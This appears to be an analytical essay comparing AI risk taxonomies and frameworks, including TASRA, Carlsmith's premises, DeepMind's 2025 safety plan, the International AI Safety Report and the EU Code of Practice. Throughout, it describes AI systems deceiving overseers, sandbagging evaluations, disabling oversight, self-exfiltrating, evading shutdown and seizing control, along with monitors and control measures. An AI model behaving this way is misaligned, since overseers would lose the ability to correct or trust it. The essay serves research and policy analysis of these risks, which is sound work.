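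To make step 4 seem less strange, the paper compares it to ants that live on acacia trees. Some species feed on the tree, lose the ability to digest anything else, and so have to protect it. A society that couldn't feed itself without automated companies would similarly have to protect them, even if they were harming it.

Critch had published several versions of the story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The versions differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first, and in whether they abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies or the banks automate too. All have the same outcome because they involve the same competitive pressure. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up, and it hardly matters who is in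 front. Correcting or shutting down one AI company might likewise leave the overall process unchanged. He thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and to reduce the pressure to compete.

The story uses the first, second and sixth of Carlsmith's six premises. Software that can run a company and negotiate with its rivals would probably count as an APS system, competition gives people a strong incentive to use it, and losing control in this way would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The story doesn't need premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. It doesn't need premise 4 either, because people give power to the systems, which don't have to take it against their designers' wishes. Only part of premise 5 is needed, since humanity permanently loses power through dependence rather than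 misaligned power-seeking.

The separation is less clear towards the end. If the automated companies defend their factories against a shutdown because the software learned poor objectives, they are seeking power in an unintended way. Carlsmith's premises already cover cases where many systems disempower people only in aggregate. A sceptic could add that shareholders also need oxygen, so a chief-executive program that really served them would not let it run out. On this view, programs that let it run out must be misaligned, which makes premise 3 relevant again.

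The best reply treats alignment as a matter of degree. A board that is afraid of falling behind might tell its program to stop asking for approval, and an obedient program would comply. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but a board that slowed down alone would fall behind. Each such decision slightly reduces human control of the company, even though the programs do as they are told. This explains quite well how people might lose track of what the companies are doing, but it explains the last stage less well. Shareholders who were running out of food would have every reason to insist on changes, and keeping people alive might cost an enormously productive economy very little.

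### One person or many, one system or many

Critch and Russell use paired terms to distinguish making one AI system obedient from making a world full of AI systems safe. The first word in each pair gives the number of people who delegate a task, and the second gives the number of AI systems that carry it out.

"Single/single delegation" means one person relying on one system. This is what researchers usually mean by AI alignment, and it is where something like power-seeking appears in the paper. A system that learns from a user's approval might deceive the user to get it. A system that learns from how much people use it might create new problems for them to make them rely on it more, which the paper calls racketeering. Such a system also has a reason to stop the user from switching it off. One partial remedy is an "assistance game", in which the system tries to serve the user's preferences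 but is uncertain what they are and has to learn them from the user's behaviour. Deception is then a poor strategy because it corrupts the information the system learns from. The method can still fail if engineers set up the game wrongly, and in its simplest form it does not address systems that change what their users want.

In "multi/single delegation", several people depend on one system, such as an office assistant or a program that helps design public policy. Any plan for making a system benefit society must account for at least the system, its creators, its users and everybody else. "Multi/multi delegation" involves many people and many systems, which may undo each other's work. Two airlines with perfectly obedient pricing programs could still end up in a price war that ruins both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already used these terms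 to organise a research agenda. It also included "single/multi", for one person and several systems, which TASRA omits.

Solving single/single delegation therefore would not solve the multi/multi problem. The production web story illustrates the gap between the two, but only to the extent that one believes obedient systems could bring about its ending.

### Where a power-seeking system would go

None of the six types in the tree is specific to power-seeking AI. Critch and Russell discuss a system's incentive to avoid being switched off under "worse than expected", a natural place for it if the creators meant well. But none of the five questions is about the machine's goals, so the same behaviour can be classified under any of the six types.

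The trading program from the discussion of PS-alignment finds an unguarded password and copies itself to outside servers. If it then gathers money and computing power, evades everyone who tries to switch it off, and wrecks the economy, the classification of that harm depends entirely on who made the program and what they intended.

| Creators | Type |
|---|---|
| Dozens of groups published the parts, and nobody is primarily accountable for the whole | Diffusion of responsibility |
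| A firm built it as an experiment and expected it to manage one small fund | Bigger than expected |
| A firm sold it to banks around the world and foresaw no serious danger | Worse than expected |
| A firm saw it try to copy itself in tests and released it anyway to keep up with a rival | Wilful indifference |
| A gang built it to empty bank accounts and then lost control of it | Criminal weaponisation |
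| A government built it to damage an enemy's economy and then lost control of it | State weaponisation |

In Carlsmith's argument, all six are versions of one event, in which a system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. This includes the cases involving the gang and the government, because neither wanted the program to escape.

"Wilful indifference" is also a difficult category. The third question is whether the creators expected a substantial risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so if one of their systems later ran out of control, the company could hardly claim that the risk had not occurred to it. Since the company would have expected the risk but not intended harm, the disaster would count as wilful indifference even if the company had spent years on precautions. The name suits a firm that tolerates pollution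 or misinformation for profit, but not one that foresaw a danger, worked hard to prevent it and failed, and the tree has no other type for such a firm.

### Harm by someone other than the creator

The tree also handles malicious users poorly. Suppose a terrorist uses a company's ordinary chatbot to plan an attack that harms a whole society. The company is a unified group, it expected its product to have a large impact, and it did not intend any harm. The attack therefore falls under "worse than expected" or, if the company foresaw the danger, "wilful indifference". The terrorist's intentions don't affect the classification, because every question after the first is about the creators.

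Critch and Russell do not follow their own tree. Under "criminal weaponisation" they discuss AI that falls into the wrong hands, such as delivery-drone software repurposed to carry explosives and a therapy program whose goal is changed to causing trauma. Yet they put the leaked hate speech under "bigger than expected", although the people who used it were malicious too. If we counted anyone who alters a program as the creator of a new one, the tree would place the drones and the therapy program under "criminal weaponisation", but not the chatbot, because the terrorist uses it exactly as the company supplied it.

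The confusion matters because the paper proposes a defence that an innocent creator would use against a malicious stranger. Its example is a program that describes pictures but refuses any that contain a person, so that nobody can use it to track people. A hacker could take the program apart and remove the check. Cryptographers have been developing ways to scramble a program so that it behaves as before but resists being taken apart, though the paper described these as too inefficient for practical use. Deciding when to use such a defence requires knowing whether the threat comes from the creators or somebody else, and the tree does not include that question.

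### Responsibility and resistance to correction

Sorting by accountability works best on harms that people overlook because nobody is obviously to blame. Critch and Russell compare these harms to lead in food. The amount in one meal is too small to notice, so diners can't protect themselves, and a regulator has to test the food for them. They want governments to regulate algorithms in a similar way, with one or more institutions monitoring how the world's automated systems interact and checking whether people could still shut them down. For technology that turns out bigger than expected, they suggest building systems that take account of how many copies are running. Advice to have lunch in Central Park may help one person, but the park would be badly overcrowded if a million copies of a program gave the same advice. Negligence calls for outside audits and for systems that auditors can understand.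 Someone who only listed the ways a single system can go wrong could easily miss all of these measures.

The tree's questions cover only who the creators were and what they expected or intended, not whether people can correct a system once it has gone wrong. The email assistant that makes people anxious and the trading program that evades shutdown can both be "worse than expected". The company can withdraw the assistant once it notices the harm, but the trading program will work against anyone who tries to stop it. Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because of this difference, which may affect the size of the eventual harm more than anything the creators expected.

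Later classifications again include the AI system as a possible cause. *The AI risk repository* lists TASRA among its source documents, but it sorts causes partly by whether a human or an AI is responsible (*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, 2026). Critch made a similar change in a second decision tree, written with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Their *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans. They observe that TASRA does not explicitly consider such events and does not address whether people were involved in causing a catastrophe, or how many were. Their tree first separates cases by whether anyone intended to kill, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system.

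Critch and Tsimerman's story for the AI category is close to Carlsmith's argument. Imitating people has given a social media program a human-like desire to survive, and it worries that they might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over the code of a more capable system, and the two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. After a war, they build an economy that does not need people and harvest the survivors for materials. But the category depends on an intention to kill, and power-seeking does not require one. If the two systems had taken over and let people starve without intending anyone to die, the result would be classed as unintentional in Critch and Tsimerman's tree. Their example of that category is a world in which robots gain legal rights, outvote and outspend humans, and cover the farmland with solar panels.

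## DeepMind's 2025 division into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Critch and Tsimerman classify disasters by whose intention lay behind them. Shah and colleagues, in their April 2025 paper, consider intention for a more practical purpose, which is to group risks by remedy. Their groups depend mostly on which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a developer planning its defences needs to know whom or what it is defending against.

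### Four areas and their remedies

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses a system to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI system is an adversary | A system gives answers that convince its overseers, though it knows they are wrong |
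| Mistakes | An AI system directly causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will | The world is complex | A system burns out a power line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and so on | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

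The terrorist with the chatbot, who did not fit well in Critch and Russell's tree, is a clear case of misuse. The remedy is to keep him away from dangerous capabilities. A developer first tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use and limits the riskiest abilities to vetted customers. The developer also guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief can remove many of the safeguards with some extra training.

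Shah and colleagues expect AI to strain the institutions that now prevent most large-scale deliberate harm. AI could give one person the expertise of a weapons laboratory and the equivalent of a large workforce, so someone who today can use one car as a weapon might in future be able to use a fleet. It could also help that person avoid detection, and it could develop faster than laws and police forces adapt.

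DeepMind's plan against a misaligned system has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which requires good feedback even on work that people can't easily judge. For example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages written by an AI system, but a second system could point to a flaw in a few lines for the lawyer to check. In a version of this called "debate", two copies of a system criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. The second line assumes that training has failed. The developer limits what the system can reach and uses monitors that need little compute to pass its most suspicious actions to more capable monitors.

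The evidence for debate was mixed when the paper came out. In one set of experiments that Shah and colleagues cite, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weaker AI judge directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In another, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

The plans for misuse and misalignment both include monitoring and limits on access, so the remedies are less distinct than the grouping suggests. They differ in whether the developer is watching the user or the model. A team tests defences against misuse by acting as a malicious customer, and tests defences against misalignment by training or prompting the model to attempt something harmful and seeing how far it gets.

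This way of sorting also explains why loss of control is not one of the four areas. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, treats it as a single danger, while Shah and colleagues divide it between three areas. They class deliberately setting a system loose as misuse, because they expect the defences to resemble those against a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. They count a system's escape against everyone's wishes as misalignment, and they call it a structural risk if people gradually let control slip away.

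"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says that its four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A single event can belong to two areas, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal, or to none. Critch and Russell's tree assigns every societal-scale harm to exactly one category, but knowing the category may give a developer very little help in deciding what to do. DeepMind's division gives up the guarantee of a single category for each harm in exchange for categories that come with guidance on what to do.

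Overlap between areas matters little in a scheme like this, because a developer can apply the remedies from both. Gaps are more serious, because a reader who can't place a danger in any of the four areas doesn't know whether the danger is remote or the list is incomplete, and has no set of remedies to start from.

### What a system "knows"

The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes, but Shah and colleagues use it much more broadly than in everyday speech. Their precise definition, which doesn't mention knowledge, counts an AI system's behaviour as misaligned if it produces outputs that cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. If a chatbot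 tells a joke about death to someone who is at a funeral but hasn't said so, the harm has an extrinsic reason, so the joke counts as a mistake.

A system can "know" something in this sense without being able to say it. Suppose a program that assesses loan applications rejects members of an ethnic minority more often than others, but never mentions ethnicity when asked for its reasons. Researchers might still be able to train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to show that the model infers each applicant's ethnicity and changes its assessment accordingly. That would make the behaviour misaligned. The paper compares this to a person's unconscious biases.

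Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward, and flawed "cognition" with some other cause, such as false beliefs or unwanted goals. They concede that the two may be hard to separate, as in their example of flattery. In one study, a model's verdict on an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, which would be an incorrect input. The model also seems to infer how the user feels and base its verdict partly on that, which is flawed cognition.

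The broad definition suits the proposed remedy, which Shah and colleagues call "informed oversight". If overseers knew everything that a system knew when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output, they could rule out misalignment. For example, an overseer could ask a system about the side effects of its plan. The system would either list them or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them would appear somewhere in its internal processing. But questioning or inspecting the system would not help if it designed a new compound with destructive properties that it had no means of foreseeing, so that case counts as a mistake. In effect, Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether examining the model could reveal the problem.

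Mistakes are hard to distinguish from misalignment in practice. DeepMind's present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. DeepMind attributes mistakes to a lack of information or ability, but the ability to recognise sarcasm is a property of the model, not of its surroundings. If a probe showed that the system had recognised the joke and passed on the advice anyway, the same recommendation would count as misaligned, so nobody could tell which it was from the recommendation alone.

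The definition also seems to cover failures that most people would call mistakes. For example, a medical model trained on records with a misplaced decimal point might recommend a lethal dose. The model is trying to heal the patient, so Carlsmith would not call it misaligned. But it seems to meet DeepMind's definition, because the paper gives incorrect training data as an example of an intrinsic reason and the designers would not endorse the recommendation.

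### What the plan leaves out

DeepMind's technical programme covers only two of the four areas, misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes mainly because they trust safety engineering to handle them. They add that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop an accident. They think a mistake could still do severe harm in two settings. A system doing research might unknowingly invent something dangerous, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. An army under pressure from its rivals might also use AI where the stakes are extreme.

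For such settings they suggest keeping AI systems out, having a separate program check each action before it takes effect, or introducing the systems in stages, as developers do with self-driving cars. They also expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes. The research exception still looks large, because accelerating science is among the main benefits they expect from AGI, and so it would be ordinary to use a system that might invent something dangerous.

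"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" gives a wide range of examples of structural risks. Artificial companions might draw people away from real relationships, automation might take away the sense of achievement people get from work, and surveillance might make a dictatorship permanent. An AI system might turn out to be conscious, which would raise the question of how people ought to treat it. The researchers doubt that all of these would amount to severe harm, and they think deciding what counts as a solution may require political debate. They expect their own research to help a little, because a regulator can only require developers to train models to a certain standard if developers know how.

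In a footnote, Shah and colleagues connect this exclusion to Critch's work. They would class most harms from failures of "multi/multi" alignment, which involves many people and many AI systems, as primarily structural risks. The production web is one such harm, so the DeepMind plan mostly leaves aside the danger that Critch and Russell most wanted to add.

Shah and colleagues leave goal drift and superintelligence out of the plan for a different reason. They think it is too early to work on them. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which defences against severe harm have to be ready before the harm occurs, but defences designed too early may be useless or counterproductive. They resolve this by assuming that AI abilities won't make large jumps as long as the computing power and research effort behind them grow gradually. If that is right, developers will see new dangers coming in time.

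Goal drift could happen if a system learned so much while running that its basic concepts changed, and its goals changed with them, so that its safety training no longer applied. Shah and colleagues argued that systems in 2025 were too poor at learning new things from context for this to be a near-term problem. Part of their evidence was performance on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now out of date because later systems have scored much higher on the first version. The paper recommends monitoring how well systems learn from context to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible, though a good score on puzzles doesn't show that a system's goals will drift.

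Superintelligence would have abilities that nobody can yet foresee, and the hope is that aligned AI systems will help align their more capable successors. Only the first line of defence supports this hope, because developers couldn't rely on a merely contained system to try its best at aligning the next one, even if it did no severe harm.

The assumption of gradual progress also allows for rapid change, because it ties progress to inputs rather than calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. New abilities could then arrive before anyone had defences against them. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, though they say it is hard to predict which kind of research would gain more.

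Google DeepMind does not appear to have revised the four areas since April 2025. The announcement from Google DeepMind (2025) called mistakes "accidents", presumably without meaning to change the content of that area. The company's separate safety rules for its most capable models have changed more. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded them to cover misaligned models that might interfere with operators' attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version of these rules published in April 2026, sets capability thresholds for misuse and for a combined category of misalignment and automated AI research. It mentions structural risks only as one way automated AI research could lead to harm.

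### The six premises

Power-seeking appears within misalignment, as part of "deceptive alignment", the risk that most concerns Shah and colleagues. A deceptively aligned system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. In their example, a company rewards a programming system according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The system learns to pursue acceptance of its changes, which is not quite the same goal as writing good code. It takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and relax their oversight, it slips in a flaw that lets it release code without review, then releases a great deal of bad code.

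Three conditions must all hold to produce such a system. The training has to reward the wrong thing, which is very common and hard to avoid. The system has to be able to plan while it is running, which Shah and colleagues think very likely as abilities improve. It also has to learn an undesirable long-term goal that fits its training. Shah and colleagues are least sure about this last condition, and rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. In April 2025 they had examples of systems that learned the wrong goal, but none in which that goal was long-term.

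Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. DeepMind doesn't compare the two, but it comes closest when it considers a range of possibilities. At one end, existing training methods are largely enough, and at the other, nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities. DeepMind doesn't assign a probability to any point in between. A developer that can't tell where it is in that range has reason to take precautions, so the plan doesn't depend on the premise being more likely true than false.

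Shah and colleagues treat Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, as a background assumption. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030 and see no fundamental barrier that would stop progress at the human level. They plan for a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Carlsmith's requirement is narrower but stricter, because an APS system must outperform the best humans at something that brings real power.

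Carlsmith's second premise, about incentives, falls under structural risks and governance, both of which the paper leaves to others. The paper acknowledges that if one careless developer races ahead, restraint by the rest may accomplish little. Carlsmith needs incentives to explain why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. DeepMind has little need to explain why someone would want to build AGI, because it is already trying to build it.

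The largest change comes at the end of the argument. Shah and colleagues replace Carlsmith's last three premises, which run from a trillion dollars of damage to existential catastrophe, with a single threshold of severe harm. The disempowerment they describe can happen on a small scale. In another of their examples, a system helping to plan a new city believes it knows better than the residents. It fabricates polls in favour of its plan and hides complaints, so the residents lose their say over their city, but the rest of humanity is unaffected.

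As a result, someone can reject Carlsmith's conclusion and still accept DeepMind's plan. The superforecasters, for example, expected people to contain misaligned systems before the damage became permanent. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will disempower humanity, but a much weaker reason to do without monitoring and access controls, which are among the tools people would use to contain such systems.

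### Three hard cases

If a government developed an AI system to poison a rival country's water supply and the system worked as intended, the attack would belong to none of the four areas. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that goes against the developer's intent, and a mistake requires consequences that the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends. In Critch and Russell's tree, the attack would fall under state weaponisation.

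The gap is dangerous, though understandable in a plan that a developer wrote for itself, since a malicious developer would not carry out the plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. If the developer has bad intentions, a system that reliably does what its developer wants makes the harm possible. Shah and colleagues touch on the problem when they include permanent dictatorship among the structural risks, but this fits badly with their definition, because dictators usually intend to stay in power.

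An employee who secretly alters a company's model is easier to classify under misuse, which includes modifying a system as well as giving it instructions. One of the paper's security measures is to limit how many people can access the weights on their own. If the head of the company orders the change, the case is harder to classify again, because it is unclear whose wishes count as the developer's.

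The second case is a long series of errors. A program decides how much water to release from a country's reservoirs. Rainfall is slowly changing, but the program's data don't show it, so every decision is slightly wrong, and after 20 years the reservoirs run dry. The program had no way of knowing its decisions were wrong, which suggests classifying the harm as a mistake. But Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs, so that they can treat the surrounding society as roughly constant while the harm occurs.

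The paper defines structural risk in two ways, and the reservoir failure fits only the first. In the body of the paper, a structural risk is an unintended harm whose cause extends over so long a period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. In the summary at the start, the harm has to arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one system's safety controls must not be enough to prevent it. The failure doesn't meet this second definition, because a yearly check of the program's forecasts against the actual water levels would probably have been enough. It is also too slow to count as a mistake, so it would fit neither category. Sorting by remedy would put it with mistakes, because the yearly check is ordinary safety engineering.

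Shah and colleagues give an example of the third case. A developer trains a system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it whenever it is caught using inside information. The system therefore gets the most reward by breaking the rules without being caught. Training may shape it to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by making it forget the fraudulent step. Such a system doesn't know, in the ordinary sense, that it is doing anything wrong. It still counts as misaligned, because the rewards it received caused the fraud.

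This result makes sense given the remedy. An overseer who only asked the system whether it had done anything illegal would get a sincere denial, and a test for lying would find nothing. Someone who examined how the developer had rewarded the system, or looked for the part of the model that tracks whether an action is likely to be caught, might discover the problem. Describing a misaligned system as an "adversary" fits this case less well, because the system has no plan to oppose anybody.

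Carlsmith's definition gives a less certain answer. If the system's objective is to trade lawfully but it is wrong about what the law allows, the fault may lie in its belief rather than its objective, in which case it isn't misaligned in his sense. If its objective is profit and it has merely acquired a convenient belief about the law, it is misaligned. The two versions might make the same trades for years, and the difference would matter most once someone corrected their belief about the law.

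## Official and scholarly risk lists in use in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's four areas are part of a plan for its own systems, but governments and researchers need lists that cover many developers. None of the main lists in use in 2025 and 2026 gives power-seeking its own category. They mostly treat it as one possible source of "loss of control", a term with more than one official definition.

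### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise them. The report makes no policy recommendations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

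| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and other criminal content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable performance; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the labour market; loss of human autonomy |

Malicious use involves a person who intends harm and malfunctions do not, while systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new edition leaves these out because it concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest. Leaving them out does not imply that they have become less serious.

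Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would all have to hold for this to happen, so the entry contains a small argument. Each condition roughly matches some of Carlsmith's premises.

| Condition | What it involves | Nearest premises |
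|---|---|---|
| Capability | Planning and acting over long periods, deceiving people, evading oversight, copying itself to other computers | 1 |
| Propensity | A tendency to use these abilities against human control | 3 and 4 |
| Deployment | Access to critical systems such as energy grids, or permission to run code and spend money | 2 and 4 |

The definition assumes something close to premise 5, that people fail to contain the problem. Nothing corresponds to premise 6, because the scenarios vary in severity, up to human extinction, and the milder ones would not necessarily ruin humanity's prospects. Bengio and colleagues do not assign a probability to any of the conditions.

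Their account of propensity is also broader than Carlsmith's. It focuses mainly on misalignment but also covers people who tell a system to undermine human control, perhaps out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of restrictions. That belief could spread as people become attached to chatbots. Carlsmith excludes such cases, and Shah and colleagues class them as misuse. Classing them as malfunctions is odd, because a system that escapes on its owner's orders is working as its owner wants.

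The chapter concentrates on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the important decisions. Critch and Russell's production web is mostly passive until its last stage. Bengio and colleagues cover similar scenarios only in part, under human autonomy. They cite early evidence there that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people trust the tools' output too readily, but these effects are much less severe than being unable to shut down an economy.

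### Evidence and disagreement about loss of control

Most of the evidence in the 2026 report comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server.

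These results are better evidence of capability than of propensity. A model that disables a monitor after researchers tell it to succeed no matter what is partly following instructions. The lower test scores are more troubling because they suggest a developer could underestimate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues also report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

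They concluded that these behaviours were rudimentary and usually failed or were discovered. Loss of control would require a system to combine many abilities over long periods in the real world, which they judged beyond the systems of the time. But they considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

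Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is because they have different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, which amounts to rejecting premise 1. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, which is closer to rejecting premise 5, a premise on which the superforecasters also differed sharply from Carlsmith.

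Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about, as a gap in the evidence. Carlsmith's premises are a coarse attempt at one. Bengio and colleagues also say it is hard to decide how capable a model would have to be before governments should require safeguards.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the 2026 report, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Loss of control is therefore a systemic risk under the Act, while the report classifies it as a malfunction. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in the report but has no entry of its own on the EU's main list.

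The AI Act requires the developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to a European Commission statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July 2025 the EU's AI Office published a Code of Practice for them. *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the Code is voluntary. The Code is meant to help developers show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

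The Code's safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specify four systemic risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. Loss of control
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Loss of control is the only one of the four risks defined by people's inability to control the model, while the other three mostly concern what people might do with it. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking behaviour.

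Power-seeking also appears in a separate list of ten "propensities" that could give rise to systemic risk, where it shares an entry with resistance to goal modification. Other entries include discriminatory bias and a tendency to make things up. A developer using the Code needs only to treat power-seeking as one of many warning signs, while Carlsmith relies on it to explain how a flawed objective could threaten humanity's whole future.

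The Code's definition of loss of control is also much easier to meet than the 2026 report's. Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers, and its developer takes two days to find and delete the copies, at little cost. The case seems to fit the Code's wording, because people could not reliably shut the agent down for those two days. It doesn't fit the report's definition, because regaining control cost little, and it falls far short of the permanent disempowerment in premise 5.

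Suppose AI systems run a country's farms, and people could switch them off but would starve if they did. Regaining control would be extremely costly, which is part of Bengio and colleagues' definition, though they would probably call the case passive. The case fits the Code less well, because people can still shut the systems down. A regulator who looked only for models that resist shutdown could miss it.

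Developers must always assess the four specified risks and should also look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The Code gives examples of other risks to consider, including major accidents and risks to democratic processes, the environment, economic security and the welfare of non-human animals or other beings. It also mentions risks from the concentration of power. Carlsmith's argument leaves out cases where people concentrate power deliberately. Early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights in the main list, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In the final version, risks to fundamental rights are one of five broad types that a developer should consider.

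However, a risk is systemic under the Code only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. If thousands of employers use similar hiring software that keeps rejecting the same group of applicants, the harm may be large, but it isn't systemic in this sense when older and weaker models could cause it too. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might soon pass that threshold.

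Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the Code has to identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Signatories have to investigate whether a particular model could contribute to loss of control, but they don't have to believe that loss of control is likely.

### What the MIT repository counts

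Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere have collected existing lists into a database. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, up from 43 documents in the first release in August 2024. The latest additions, in December 2025, were nine frameworks and about 200 categories of risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The live database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, still covered 74 documents in June 2026.

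The researchers classify each risk in two ways. Their causal taxonomy, which they adapted from Yampolskiy's, groups risks by what causes them, whether they are intentional and when they occur.

| Question | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: what causes it? | AI 42%; humans 38%; other or unclear 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%; no 35%; unclear 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%; after deployment 62%; both or unclear 25% |

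Power-seeking is hard to classify by intent. If a system hides from its developers to protect its own goal, the risk seems intentional because the deception is an expected result of pursuing that goal, but the developers did not intend it. Risks that the sources attribute to intentional action by an AI system after deployment make up 5% of the total. Deliberate human action after deployment accounts for 18%, and unintentional harm by AI systems after deployment for 14%. The 5% figure is not a count of power-seeking, because it can include a system that somebody programmed to deceive.

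The domain taxonomy sorts risks by hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The entry closest to Carlsmith's argument is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", whose description mentions systems that seek power.

| Entry | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones (one subdomain) | 7% | 49% |
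| Malicious actors and misuse (three subdomains) | 16% | 73% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (six subdomains) | 19% | 77% |

The subdomain for conflicting goals has fewer entries than the whole domains of misuse and socioeconomic harm, but more than any single subdomain of either. Each misuse subdomain has 5% or 6% of the risks, and no socioeconomic subdomain has more than 4%. The ranking therefore depends on how finely the researchers divided each domain.

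Even a fair count would not show which risks are most probable or important. Travel guides probably warn about pickpockets more often than earthquakes, but that does not mean pickpockets are worse. The MIT researchers acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact.

The documents are not independent of each other either. The repository counts two papers on the risks of language models by DeepMind's Laura Weidinger and her colleagues, one from 2021 and one from 2022, and its domain taxonomy started from the 2022 paper. An author who divides misuse into ten kinds also adds more entries than one who treats it as a single danger, even if both are equally worried about it.

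The counts also depend on which documents the researchers included. They wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about only one category of risk. Carlsmith's report is not among the 74, although it examines power-seeking in far more detail than most lists could. The repository includes Critch and Russell's taxonomy, but the researchers didn't code it under conflicting goals, presumably because none of its six types is specific to power-seeking. A count of categories can therefore miss a danger that a document discusses at length.

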